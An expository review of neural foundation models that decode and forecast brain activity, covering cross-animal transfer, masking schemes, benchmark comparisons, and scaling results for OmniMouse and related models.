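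On new sessions from one of those monkeys, unit identification reached 0.968, the same as a model trained from scratch on each session. On a monkey new to the model, it reached 0.901 when the animal reached outwards from the centre of a screen, slightly below the 0.919 of models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the score to 0.938. The frozen network did less well when Ryoo, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models*, allowed the models to use only past activity, as a real implant must. For the new monkey, a larger POYO model then scored 0.82 with unit identification and 0.89 with full fine-tuning, against 0.87 from scratch.

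Ye and colleagues compared three sources of pretraining data, each with about 20,000 one-second trials: other sessions from the same monkey, sessions from a second monkey, and recordings made during other tasks. After fine-tuning on five minutes of data from the target session, NDT2 did better with any of the three than with no pretraining. In recordings where software had sorted the spikes by neuron, data from the second monkey helped about as much as data from the same monkey.

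The neuroscientist Juan Gallego offers an explanation for this in the essay in The Transmitter that compared these models with chatbots. He argues that many brain functions are better described by patterns of activity across a whole population of neurons than by individual neurons, each with its own job. When a monkey compares two stimuli, all the neurons in its prefrontal cortex take part in two sets of collective patterns, one for what the stimulus was and one for when it came. There do not seem to be separate neurons for each. Researchers can recover such patterns from different samples of the population, and the patterns are similar in different animals that perform the same behaviour.

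The simplest mathematical version has two shared patterns, z₁ and z₂, which rise and fall as an animal moves. Each neuron's departure from its average activity is its own mix of the two. In one monkey, neuron A follows z₁, B follows z₂ and C follows z₁ + z₂. In another, neuron D follows z₁ − z₂ and E follows z₁ + 3z₂. No neuron in the second monkey matches one in the first, but if hand speed is 3z₁ + z₂ in both monkeys, it equals 3A + B in the first and 2D + E in the second. A model that has learned the rule for hand speed from the first monkey only has to learn how the second monkey's neurons mix the patterns, which takes far less data than learning everything again. Unit identification does roughly this, though real networks and neurons are not linear.

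Gallego adds that the patterns are often similar across related tasks, but neuroscientists cannot predict when they will be. Most of the evidence comes from one brain region during similar tasks, or from several related regions during one task. The transfer results are consistent with his explanation but don't prove it. Pretraining may also help in less interesting ways, such as by teaching the network how noisy spikes are or by making it easier to tune.

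### Learning by filling in what is hidden

POYO learns from neural recordings paired with measurements of behaviour. OmniMouse is pretrained by masking, in which the network fills in hidden parts of the data, and this method needs only neural activity. What the network learns depends a good deal on what the researchers hide.

In the toy recording, one could hide the third row of the table and have the network infer it from the rows before and after, as the original NDT does. Hiding the last row teaches the network to forecast from earlier rows. Hiding neuron B's column teaches it how B relates to A and C. Suppose A and B are in the hippocampus and C is in the thalamus. Hiding A and showing the network only B then teaches it relations within a region, while showing it only C teaches it relations between regions.

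Zhang and colleagues combined the last four of these schemes in a method called multi-task masking (MtM). Each training batch uses one scheme, chosen at random, and a learned "prompt" token indicates which one. They tested MtM on Neuropixels recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that run the same experiment, and scored it in bits per spike. This score is how much higher the base-2 log-likelihood of the recorded spikes is under the model than under a constant average firing rate, divided by the number of spikes. A score of zero means the model does no better than the average rate.

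These are the scores of networks trained on a single session:

| Hidden during training | Neuron from all others | Future from past | Neuron from its own region | Neuron from other regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random time steps | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.20 | 0.57 |
| Future time steps | 0.44 | 0.48 | −0.36 | 0.23 |
| Random neurons | 1.04 | −0.21 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Neurons, with only their own region visible | −9.86 | −2.97 | 0.32 | −9.06 |
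| Neurons, with only other regions visible | 0.92 | 0.01 | −0.58 | 0.90 |
| MtM with prompt | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

A network trained to reconstruct neurons' activity from other neurons in the same region does very badly when it has to use neurons from the rest of the brain instead, even though the data and the architecture are the same. MtM does reasonably well at every task and even beats the specialised networks at forecasting and at prediction within a region.

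Zhang and colleagues then pretrained MtM on 34 mice and fine-tuned it on five others. Compared with training on each session alone, the forecasting score rose from 0.28 to 0.46 bits per spike, and the score for predicting hidden neurons rose from 1.00 to 1.11. Decoding hardly changed, with accuracy at predicting the mouse's left or right choice going from 85 to 88 percent. A model pretrained only by hiding random time steps did slightly better, at 89 percent. OmniMouse extends the same approach to 119 combinations of visible and hidden data.

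### Decoding behaviour, and joining it with encoding

Supervised models are trained directly to predict the quantity researchers want to decode. Azabou, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-session, multi-task neural decoding from distinct cell-types and brain regions*, trained POYO+ on calcium imaging of more than 100,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 256 mice. One network learned 12 decoding tasks together, including predicting the mouse's running speed, the angle of the stripes on the screen and the current frame of a film. The final query includes a learned label for the task, so the same network can produce any of the 12 outputs.

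The data were very uneven. Half the sessions had fewer than 62 neurons, and some had five. For one stimulus, moving stripes, a version trained on all the relevant sessions was nearly 10 percent better on average than small networks trained on single sessions, although the team had tried more than 80,000 variants of the single-session models. Adding the other tasks further improved several results, mostly for behaviour.

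Decoders for implants also have to be fast. POYO reprocesses a full second of activity for each new prediction. Ryoo and colleagues' model, POSSM, keeps POYO's spike tokens but compresses each 50 milliseconds of activity into a single list of numbers, which it passes to a recurrent network. It matches the accuracy of transformers at up to nine times the speed. Each step takes less than 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The pretrained version has about 8 million parameters.

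POSSM also gives an unusual example of transfer between species. Ryoo and colleagues pretrained it on recordings from monkeys reaching for targets, then fine-tuned it on recordings from a person who imagined writing letters by hand. Pretraining raised accuracy from 95.8 to 97.3 percent in one version, and from about 92 or 93 to nearly 98 percent in two others. The gains are only a few points in one person, and the best versions reached similar accuracy. The result therefore suggests that monkey and human motor cortex share some structure, but doesn't show how much.

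A good architecture can matter more than pretraining. Fang, Canfield and colleagues (2026), in *RPNT*, tested a newer transformer on the same monkey recordings. On the hardest test, a new monkey reaching for randomly placed targets, the model scored 0.84 without pretraining and 0.85 with pretraining and modest fine-tuning. The best pretrained POSSM scored 0.77. Fang and colleagues took the scores for older models from Ryoo and colleagues' paper, so small differences in data preparation could explain some of the gap. RPNT pretrains without behavioural labels, so it can use many more recordings. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026) adds self-supervised training to a POYO-style decoder for the same reason.

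*Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes NEDS, a model that predicts neural activity from behaviour (encoding) and behaviour from neural activity (decoding). It turns each kind of data into separate tokens for every 20-millisecond step and feeds both to one transformer. Training alternates between four masks. One hides all the neural activity to train encoding, and another hides all the behaviour to train decoding. The other two hide random tokens, which the model restores either from the same kind of data or from both kinds. For encoding, NEDS uses the animal's movements, its choice and the likely side of the next stimulus, whereas a digital twin predicts neural activity from video.

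Zhang and colleagues trained NEDS on data from 73 mice, then fine-tuned it on data from ten more. This improved encoding by 24 percent and decoding by 4 to 11 percent over training on each of the ten separately. NEDS also decoded 1 to 13 percent better than POYO+ and 11 to 37 percent better than NDT2. The model can be used to compare how strongly each behavioural variable is related to neural activity. Wheel speed alone gave an encoding score of 0.12 bits per spike and the mouse's choice 0.06, compared with 0.27 for all the variables together.

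### Forecasting a whole fish brain

A larval zebrafish is small and transparent, so a microscope can film calcium signals from most of its brain at once. ZAPBench, a public benchmark, uses such a recording to score how well models forecast the activity of individual neurons. The recording covers nearly the whole brain, whereas an electrode recording leaves out almost all of the neurons that influence the recorded ones.

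*POCO* (2025) describes a forecasting model for recordings of this kind. A small network predicts each neuron's future activity from its own past. A second network, adapted from POYO, summarises the recent activity of the whole population. It then uses each neuron's embedding as a query to compute the population's influence on that neuron as two sets of numbers, γ and β, which scale and shift the values inside the small network. The design assumes that a neuron's own history predicts much of its future and that the rest of the brain modifies the forecast. Most of the experiments used only three attention layers.

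Whole-brain forecasting looks the most like what an emulation would have to do of all the tasks in this family, because an emulation also has to run forward in time. But a forecasting model starts from recorded activity and predicts what comes next without representing the connections that produce the activity.

### A common test on 139 mice

Until recently, almost every team tested its model on its own choice of data and tasks. BrainWideBench provides a common test, built on more than 600 hours of recordings by the International Brain Laboratory from 276 brain regions in 139 mice. Each mouse turned a wheel to bring a striped patch to the centre of a screen. Andre and colleagues use 126 of the mice for pretraining and the other 13 for testing. The data contain about 600,000 units, but only 11 percent pass every quality check, including a minimum firing rate.

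The benchmark has three suites of tasks. In the first, models decode eight variables: licking, whisker movement, wheel speed, the speed of each front paw, the contrast of the stimulus, the mouse's choice and whether it received a reward. They may adapt to the first part of a session before being tested on the last 40 percent of its trials. In the second, they predict the activity of hidden neurons and the last 200 milliseconds of activity. In the third, they identify which of ten broad brain regions a neuron belongs to, without any region labels from the test animals. This suite is scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each region equal weight.

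| Model | Behaviour, average rank (lower is better) | Hidden neurons, bits per spike | Forecasting, bits per spike | Brain region, best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POYO+ | 2.53 | – | – | 0.13 |
| POSSM | 3.18 | – | – | 0.13 |
| NDT with stitching | 3.58 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| MtM | 4.05 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| NuCLR | – | – | – | 0.65 |
| Best model trained on single sessions | 3.74 | 0.42 | 0.34 | – |

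In the behaviour suite, POYO trained on single sessions had an average rank of 4.80 among the 11 models, and the pretrained POYO+ had 2.53. NDT improved from 6.80 to 3.58. The models made these gains in new animals, but pretraining may not account for all of them, because POYO+ learned every decoding task together while the single-session models learned one at a time. The scores also improved less than the ranks suggest. Accuracy at decoding the mouse's choice rose from 63 to 69 percent, and R² for wheel speed from 0.30 to 0.36. A plain convolutional network trained on each session ranked 3.74, ahead of the pretrained MtM, and was slightly better than POYO+ at decoding whisker movement. But it needed extensive tuning for each session and task, which used more computing in total than fine-tuning a pretrained model.

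The best method for modeling neural activity depends on the task. MtM did best at predicting hidden neurons, but it was worse at forecasting than an NDT trained on single sessions, even though MtM's pretraining included forecasting. NDT with stitching did best at forecasting, but it did worse at predicting hidden neurons than LFADS, an older recurrent model without any pretraining.

The ranking reverses on the brain-region suite. POYO+, the best decoder, scored 0.13, while a simple classifier that used only the gaps between a neuron's spikes scored 0.52. NuCLR, a model designed to learn about individual neurons, scored 0.65.

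Zhang and colleagues had earlier reported that a classifier could tell five brain regions apart with 83 percent accuracy from NEDS's neuron embeddings, even though NEDS had never received region labels. But the classifier was trained on labelled neurons from the same ten mice it was tested on. BrainWideBench, which did not include NEDS, tests the harder problem of identifying regions in new mice without any labels from those mice. Embeddings can contain information about anatomy in one group of animals but be arranged differently in another.

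No method did well in all three suites, partly because developers built most methods for only some of the tasks. POYO+ cannot output neural activity, for instance, and NuCLR cannot output behaviour. But the benchmark included MtM and NDT with stitching in all three suites, and neither came near the leaders in every one. The benchmark covers only one species, one recording method and one behaviour. Because it has only 13 test animals, Andre and colleagues trust the broad groupings of models but not the exact order within them.

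### Calibration on each new animal

Nearly all of these models need some recordings from an animal before they can make predictions about it. Part of the network is shared, but other parameters are specific to particular neurons or sessions, such as POYO's table of embeddings or the matrices used for stitching. A newly recorded neuron has no fitted parameters, and its number in the data file doesn't indicate what it does. Researchers have to record some of its activity and adjust the new parameters until the predictions fit. In the two-pattern example, the network has already learned the rule for hand speed but not how D and E mix the patterns. Digital twins are divided in the same way, with a shared core and a fitted readout for each neuron.

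The data required depend on the training method. MtM and NDT can adapt to a new animal's neurons from neural activity alone, though they still need behavioural measurements to decode behaviour. POYO+ and POSSM need those measurements from the start. In BrainWideBench's behaviour suite, models train on the first 40 percent of a session's trials, or about half an hour of recording. Even a few minutes of such data can be laborious to collect from a paralysed patient, who cannot make the movements a decoder is supposed to learn.

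Calibration also goes out of date. When Andre and colleagues trained a model on the early part of a session and tested how well it predicted neural activity at the end, scores dropped sharply in nearly every session. They think this happens because the probe drifts and the software gradually gets worse at matching spikes to neurons. The suite on neural activity therefore mixes training and test periods in five-minute blocks, which makes its scores more stable but the task easier than predicting activity later in the day.

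Two models are partial exceptions. NuCLR computes a neuron's embedding directly from its activity, so it can process a new animal without further training, but it only identifies neurons. Fang and colleagues say that NDT3, which succeeded NDT2 and was trained on hundreds of datasets, has some ability to decode without calibration. Andre and colleagues still list decoding and activity prediction with little or no calibration as a problem for future work.

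## How prediction improves with more data and larger models

Pretraining on many animals usually improves a model's predictions. But comparing one pretrained model with one single-session model can't show whether ten times as many recordings would help again, or whether a larger network would help more. Developers of language models use scaling laws to answer such questions. Andre and colleagues consider it an open question whether similar laws hold for neural activity.

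A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or its compute. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, give the standard form, which comes from work on language models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error on data it did not train on, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the error that arises because the network is too small to represent every pattern in the data. B/D^β is the error that arises because the network trained on too few examples. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each term shrinks, and A and B set its scale. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data. For a neuron, it includes the randomness of the cell's firing. To find the five constants, researchers train many models with different values of N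 and D and fit the formula to their errors.

Suppose, as an invented example, that both exponents are 0.3, the size term is 0.02 and the data term is 0.20. A tenfold increase in N or D multiplies the matching term by 10^−0.3, or about one half. A tenfold larger network therefore removes about 0.01 of error, while tenfold more data removes about 0.10. Even an infinitely large network could remove only 0.02, so researchers who kept enlarging it would soon see almost no gain and conclude that size no longer mattered. That would be true only for the amount of data they had. With roughly 2,000 times as much data, the data term would also fall to 0.02, and enlarging the network would then help as much as adding recordings.

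The gains from more data can also level off. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) describes how the error of a fixed-size network falls with more training data and then flattens, earlier and at a higher level for a small network than for a large one.

### What Willeke and colleagues varied

The largest scaling study on individual neurons, OmniMouse, appeared in April 2026 and uses recordings of about 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice in 323 sessions. Willeke and colleagues trained networks of five sizes, named 1M, 5M, 20M, 80M and 300M, on all 323 sessions. In a second experiment, they trained the 5M, 20M and 80M networks on collections of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 sessions, each containing all the smaller ones. They tested every model on held-out recordings from the same seven mice. Because all seven are also in the training data, the scores measure how well the models predict unseen activity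 in mice they were trained on.

Each training example is a two-second window of activity from 4,096 randomly chosen neurons in one session. One of the 119 masks determines which parts the network receives and which it must predict. Willeke and colleagues leave a gap of a sixth of a second between the visible past and the hidden final second, because their interpolation of the slow recordings could otherwise leak some of the hidden activity into the input.

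The networks' names give only the approximate size of the main stack of transformer layers, which grows from 2 layers to 24. With the video encoder and other shared parts, the shared network has between 6 million and 348 million parameters. Every version also has 779 million parameters specific to individual neurons, sessions and animals. The shared part grows 58-fold, but the total grows by less than half, from about 785 million to 1.13 billion. A statement that "size saturates" in OmniMouse refers to the shared part.

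These are the single-trial correlations on the test recordings. In the columns for other neurons, the network receives the activity of 256 cells and predicts the activity of the rest.

| Model | Sessions | Forecasting | Forecasting with video | From other neurons | From other neurons, with video | Behaviour, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 1M | 323 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
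| 5M | 323 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 20M | 323 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 80M | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 300M | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

When models are trained on all the data, the forecasting score rises from 0.18 at 1M parameters to 0.25 at 80M and stays there at 300M. Scores on the other three neural tasks rise by only 0.02 or 0.03 up to 80M and by at most 0.01 after that. Beyond 80M, the loss on test data also flattens or begins to rise, the usual sign that a network is memorising its training examples.

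More sessions helped on every task and at all three model sizes tested. With 40 times as many sessions, the 5M network's forecasting score rose from 0.18 to 0.22, or from 0.25 to 0.32 when it also had the video. The 80M network was still improving between 64 and 323 sessions. Willeke and colleagues conclude that data, rather than model size or compute, now limits the accuracy of such models.

The table also shows that increasing model size improved forecasting considerably before the gains levelled off at a particular size. Going from 1M to 80M parameters added 0.07 to the forecasting score, more than the 0.04 that the 5M network gained from 40 times as many sessions. The two comparisons have different starting points, so they don't establish whether size matters more than data in general.

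The large networks needed a minimum amount of data before they beat the small ones, and their lead then widened with more sessions. The standard formula can't produce this pattern, because its predicted difference in error between a 5M and an 80M network depends only on the size term and is therefore the same with 8 sessions as with 323. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports the same failure for language models trained on scarce text, and replaces the formula with one in which size and data interact. Willeke and colleagues give curves for OmniMouse but no fitted exponents, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how a model with ten times the data would perform. If the lead keeps widening, though, a 300M network could well outperform an 80M one on a larger dataset.

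Willeke and colleagues varied model size and data independently, on a grid of three sizes and five collections, which makes this conclusion stronger than if they had changed only one. The grid does not include the 300M network or any collection between 64 and 323 sessions. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) shows the danger of not varying both in a neighbouring field, the modelling of gene activity in single cells. Several studies there had concluded that more data soon stops helping, one of them after pretraining 400 models. But they had not varied model size and data independently, so they could not distinguish a lack of data from a network too small to use it. The 2026 study varied both and found that a joint scaling law fitted well.

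Another weakness is that the larger collections included more sessions from three of the seven test mice. The other four had one session in every collection. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore come from extra recordings of the test animals themselves, which is less useful than a benefit from recordings of other mice. Scoring the two groups separately would show how much of the benefit comes from these extra recordings.

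### Behaviour decoding

Decoding improved more with scale than predicting neural activity did. In decoding, the network predicts gaze, pupil size and running speed from two seconds of neural activity. The average correlation rose from 0.68 for the 1M model to 0.77 for the 80M model. Extra sessions helped decoding more than they helped any other task, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

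Much of the improvement with size comes from better predictions of running speed. When the network grew from 5M to 20M parameters, the score for running speed rose from 0.57 to 0.73, while gaze went from 0.76 to 0.78 and pupil size from 0.74 to 0.75. Running speed was also the only variable on which OmniMouse did worse than older methods when all of them were trained on eight sessions. The 5M network scored 0.44, against 0.47 for POYO+ and 0.51 for CEBRA, a method that compresses neural activity and looks up the most similar moments in the training data. It isn't clear why predicting running speed should take a larger network or more data than predicting pupil size.

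The 300M network scored 0.76, slightly worse than the 80M one. This is only weak evidence that larger networks stop improving prediction, because training had not converged for behaviour, and Willeke and colleagues think longer training could have raised the scores, even for the largest network.

Noise in what the model has to predict could plausibly explain the difference between the tasks. A treadmill sensor measures running speed accurately, and a network that decodes speed can average over thousands of neurons, so randomness in any one cell matters little. A network that predicts a single cell can't average away that cell's noise. If so, behaviour decoding is the cleaner test of whether size helps, and it is also where the plateau is least certain. However, the behaviour was simple and spontaneous, so the result may not carry over to learned or more complex actions.

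### What the noise ceiling could explain

The networks might also have stopped improving because little predictable activity was left. A forecasting score of 0.25 would be 89 percent of a noise ceiling of 0.28, but only half of a ceiling of 0.50. The OmniMouse scores aren't corrected for the noise ceiling, so we can't tell from them how close the networks came to it.

The uncorrected score can understate differences between models, as an earlier contest on still images shows. *Retrospective on the SENSORIUM 2022 competition* (Willeke, Fahey and colleagues, 2023) reports several scores for the same entries. The baseline network had a single-trial correlation of 0.287 and the winner had 0.325, but they explained 44 and 56 percent of the explainable variance. The runner-up matched the winner's correlation but explained only 50 percent, because a correlation ignores whether the predicted responses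 are too large or too small. These percentages cover only the 4,319 of 7,776 neurons whose responses were reasonably repeatable. On a scale like this, a gain too small to change the second decimal place of a correlation could still correspond to a percentage point or more of explainable variance.

The ceiling can't fully explain the OmniMouse results, because it would limit the benefit of more data as well as that of a larger network. The 80M network kept improving up to 323 sessions, so it had not reached the ceiling with 64 sessions. A nearby ceiling could still make every further gain small, and because no dataset had more than 323 sessions, the gains from more data might also be about to level off.

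The ceiling would be fairly easy to estimate for encoding, because the same clip can be shown repeatedly. *Retrospective for the Dynamic Sensorium Competition* (Turishcheva, Fahey and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 Sensorium data, in which each test clip plays ten times. Maier and colleagues discuss methods that compare the response to each presentation with the average response to the others. The ceiling is hard to estimate for forecasting, because a brain never repeats the same second of past activity. Averaging over presentations also removes the variation that comes from running and alertness, which OmniMouse is supposed to predict.

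The results show that each task has its own limit, set by the information the network receives. On the same kind of target, the 80M network scores 0.25 from past activity, 0.34 when it also has the video, and 0.37 with the video and 256 other neurons. Its score kept rising as Willeke and colleagues increased the number of visible neurons from 16 to 2,048 without retraining or enlarging the network. In the formula, this lowers the floor E. Recording more neurons at once may improve prediction more than training a larger network.

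The forecasting task may use more than past neural activity, although Willeke and colleagues describe it as using that alone. In their list of masks, every mask that hides all current neural activity leaves the mouse's running and pupil data visible for the full two seconds, including the second to be predicted. If the tests used the same masks, part of the 0.25 reflects information about the mouse's current alertness, which a true forecast would not have.

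### What kind of data is short

"More data" can mean more hours of the same recordings or recordings that contain something new, and what the scaling results imply depends on which. Willeke and colleagues suspect that the images and videos shown to the mice were not varied enough. As they added sessions, the 80M network's lead over the 20M network grew faster on tasks without video than on tasks with it. That would happen if the larger network had already learned most of what it could from these videos, but also if the video tasks were closer to their performance ceiling. The network's video input is only 36 by 64 pixels, which may limit what it can learn from any film.

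The recordings are also repetitive. Willeke and colleagues note that data from about 60,000 neurons in eight mice are already enough for good predictions, probably because many neurons carry overlapping information. Another session of the same kind therefore adds less new information than its token count suggests.

Some information is missing from the recordings altogether. Calcium imaging blurs the timing of spikes, and no number of extra hours restores what the microscope failed to capture. Han, Saria and colleagues extend the scaling formula to degraded data of this sort. They write ρ for the share of the relevant information that survives, so ρ = 1 for perfect data, and propose

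L = E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ + A/N^α + (B/D^β) · ρ^−ν,

where κ, μ and ν are fitted constants. Degradation raises the data term, which more data can offset, and it also raises the floor, which more data can't. In their experiments on text, ν was about 0.19, so losing half the information would make the data term only 14 percent larger. The rise in the floor can matter much more. When Han, Saria and colleagues deliberately coarsened text, images and speech, the error curves levelled off at a higher error. They did not test neural recordings, but the formula implies that better instruments and more hours of imaging would improve predictions in different ways.

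Recordings of behaviour can make up for part of the shortage of neural data. *Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining* describes decoders that first train on monkeys' movements alone. This pretraining improved decoding on two further tasks, with both architectures and every number of neural sessions tested. Movements are much cheaper to record than neurons. How far a shortage of neural data limits decoding therefore depends partly on current training methods.

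### Training methods as an alternative explanation

The 300M network might also have stalled because of how it was trained. The neural predictions had stopped improving or begun to overfit, so more training steps alone would probably not have helped. The training settings are a more serious concern, since Willeke and colleagues list the same learning rate and weight decay for all five model sizes. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorisation.

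*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) held the amount of text fixed and enlarged the language models. Larger models eventually overfitted with the usual settings, but with a weight decay about 30 times the standard value, the loss kept falling as the models grew. OmniMouse used a weight decay of 0.1, an ordinary value for a language model. Stronger regularisation might have let the 300M network beat the 80M one on the same recordings, though the data would still have been limited to 323 sessions.

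Averaging several models can also improve prediction when the data are fixed. In the OmniMouse results on the 2023 Sensorium benchmark, a single 5M network trained only on the contest's ten mice scored 0.295, and the average of five such networks scored 0.327. An 80M network pretrained on the large dataset, with its shared part frozen, scored 0.313 alone and 0.327 as an ensemble, the same as the five small networks. Freezing probably lowered the pretrained network's scores, but the result shows that extra compute can replace some recordings even when data are the main limit.

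Better model design also improves prediction. When Willeke and colleagues trained OmniMouse-5M and MtM on the same eight sessions, OmniMouse forecast better, at 0.18 against 0.12. That difference is larger than the 0.04 gained from training on 40 times as many sessions. The comparison somewhat favours OmniMouse, because MtM was designed for spikes and did not receive the behavioural data. It still suggests that researchers could get better predictions from the recordings they already have.

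The data limit is therefore the best explanation of the plateau in neural prediction, but only for this design, these training settings and this kind of recording. This doesn't mean more compute is useless.

### Results from other kinds of recording

A study of human brains also supports gathering more data first, training longer second and enlarging the model last. In *DIVER-1*, Han, Gwon and colleagues (2025) trained models of 13 million to 1.8 billion parameters on 5,310 hours of recordings from electrodes on or inside the brains of 37 people. These electrodes pick up the combined activity of many cells, so the data differ greatly from calcium imaging of single neurons. The researchers recommend this order after varying the amount of data, the number of people, the length of training and the size of the model.

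DIVER-1 also addresses part of the worry about training settings, because its developers adjusted the learning rate and the starting values of the parameters to the width of the network, so that settings tuned on a small model also suit a large one. Increasing model size was still the least reliable way to improve. This method doesn't limit overfitting the way heavier weight decay does, so better training settings could still change how much size helps.

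In other studies, more data helped less. *iBrain* (2026) describes a model trained on human intracranial recordings and spikes. Increasing the training data from 500 to 7,160 hours raised its R² from 0.882 to 0.914 on one decoding test and from 0.887 to 0.903 on another, and the gains shrank beyond 2,000 hours. Scores this high leave little room to improve, so the share of variance left unexplained is a better measure. It fell by 27 percent on the first test and 14 percent on the second, which is modest for 14 times as much data. *iBrain* suggests that redundancy within subjects and sessions may explain the small gains.

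*SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting spikes in mice, found better forecasts with more recording sessions, but the number of sessions may have little to do with the improvement. The correlation between forecast and recorded activity rose from 0.500 with 39 sessions to 0.556 with 105. Using only the 66 added sessions gave results within about 0.003 of those from all 105 on three of the four measures. The added sessions also contained more neurons recorded at once, up to 1,998 instead of 1,240, so the network had more context for each forecast.

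Gains from model size have not saturated in every setting. In *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization* (2026), both more data and a larger transformer improved the decoding of behaviour. Widefield imaging films the surface of the cortex without separating individual cells, so it avoids some single-cell noise. The decoding result is consistent with OmniMouse, where behaviour decoding gained more from scale than the other tasks did.

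Brain scans gave even clearer evidence that larger models predict better. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) reports that predictions of people's responses to stories improved with the logarithm of both the number of stories and the number of parameters. Unlike OmniMouse, the large networks in this study were language models already trained on vast amounts of text, and the researchers used the scans only to relate the models' internal features to the brain. The number of parameters could therefore grow beyond what the scans alone could have supported.

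However, abundant data from outside the brain isn't always enough. Willeke and colleagues cite a 2024 study of image-trained networks by Gokce and Schrimpf. As those networks grew, their behaviour became more like that of primates, but their match to recorded neurons levelled off.

### Why size paid off for language models

Willeke and colleagues say their results invert the usual story of AI, in which larger models have been the main source of progress. The formula is consistent with both findings. Developers of language models had enormous amounts of text, which kept the data term small. The size term therefore made up much of the remaining error, which fell steadily as they enlarged their models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues refined this with the "Chinchilla" result that developers should increase model size and data in proportion. A common rule of thumb from that work is about 20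 tokens of text per parameter.

By that rule, 150 billion tokens would be enough for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. OmniMouse stopped improving at the model called 80M, whose shared part has 115 million parameters, so a neural token is far less useful for training than a text token. This is because successive samples of a slowly fading calcium signal are nearly the same, neighbouring neurons often fire together, and much of each sample is noise.

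The exponents of language models don't transfer to neural data either. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model receives more of the preceding text. The predictions closely matched the exponents measured in models trained on two text datasets. If the exponent comes from the statistics of the data, neural recordings will have their own, and researchers will have to measure it or derive it from the structure of brain activity.

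The inversion therefore reflects a difference between two datasets and doesn't show that OmniMouse is a different sort of learning system from a language model. Language models trained on little text also overfit when developers enlarge them, as the 2025 study of fixed data found with only 200 million tokens. That finding weakens one argument for treating neural foundation models as harmless instruments, because a plateau caused by scarce recordings could shift as the recordings improve. For now, the plateau limits what a developer can gain by spending more on computing alone. The largest OmniMouse needed at most 80 graphics processors, far fewer than a frontier language model uses.

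### Would more data bring new abilities?

Willeke and colleagues suggest that larger and richer datasets might lead to "phase transitions", in which a model suddenly gains new abilities. They argue by analogy with language models, where small reductions in error sometimes came with abilities that smaller models lacked, such as solving problems in several steps. The gains from extra neural data are also small, so they too might eventually bring new abilities.

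None of their measurements shows such a transition. Scores rise gradually with data and compute on nearly every task. The closest thing to a jump is the improvement in decoding running speed between 5M and 20M, but the networks had trained on that task from the start and had not finished learning it. OmniMouse also generalised usefully to amounts of context that were absent from its training, but its scores again changed smoothly.

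One of Willeke and colleagues' own tests counts against the analogy with language models. Researchers have reported that larger language models improve most on harder tasks. Willeke and colleagues looked for the same effect by making the neural tasks harder, with a shorter stretch of past activity or fewer visible neurons. Larger networks did not gain more on the harder versions.

Some apparent jumps in language models' abilities may also come from how they are scored. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to solve a problem. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from about 11 to 60 percent. On a pass-or-fail test, steady improvement in the underlying skill would look like a sudden new ability. OmniMouse is scored by correlation, which gives partial credit, so the same kind of progress would look gradual.

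The analogy with language models also overlooks the difference in training data. Text describes arithmetic, law and programming, so learning something about each helps a model predict text. Recordings from a mouse's visual cortex reflect what the animal sees and how alert it is. A new ability in OmniMouse would therefore more likely be something like predicting an unfamiliar mouse's neural activity without calibration than writing code. That ability would be valuable for neuroscience.

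The suggestion could still be right. To test it, researchers would have to name the ability in advance and train models at enough dataset sizes to distinguish a sudden jump in performance from steady improvement. For this test, the existing collections have too few sizes at the upper end, where they go from 64 sessions to 323 in one step.

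## Why recordings from one brain help only partly with another

OmniMouse stopped improving as it was made larger, probably because it had too few recordings. Recordings from more brains should help, but less than the amount of data would suggest. Each brain has different cells, the recordings often come from different tasks and sensors, and even one animal's activity changes from day to day. Neuroscientists call these differences heterogeneity.

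### Two neurons in an unknown order

*A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary recording of two noisy neurons, one that fires when the animal moves left and one that fires when it moves right. No quantity of recordings from other animals would reduce the data needed to find out which neuron is which.

Suppose we record pairs of neurons in which one prefers leftward movement and the other rightward. Each neuron fires an average of 6 spikes during a movement in its preferred direction and 4 during a movement the other way, with Poisson variation. A model pretrained on thousands of these pairs could learn all of this. For a new pair, it would still give even odds that neuron A is the leftward one, because the software lists the cells in an arbitrary order.

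The animal then moves left, and neuron A fires *a* spikes while neuron B fires *b*. The odds that A is the leftward neuron are (6/4)^(*a*−*b*) to 1. If A fires 6 spikes and B fires 4, the odds are 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 percent. Over five leftward movements, the leftward neuron fires ten more spikes than the other on average, and a difference of ten gives odds of about 58 to 1.

Pretraining helps here because it supplies the two firing rates and the rule that cells come in two kinds. A model trained from scratch would have to estimate these from the same few movements. But the advantage shrinks as the new animal provides more data, and eventually disappears.

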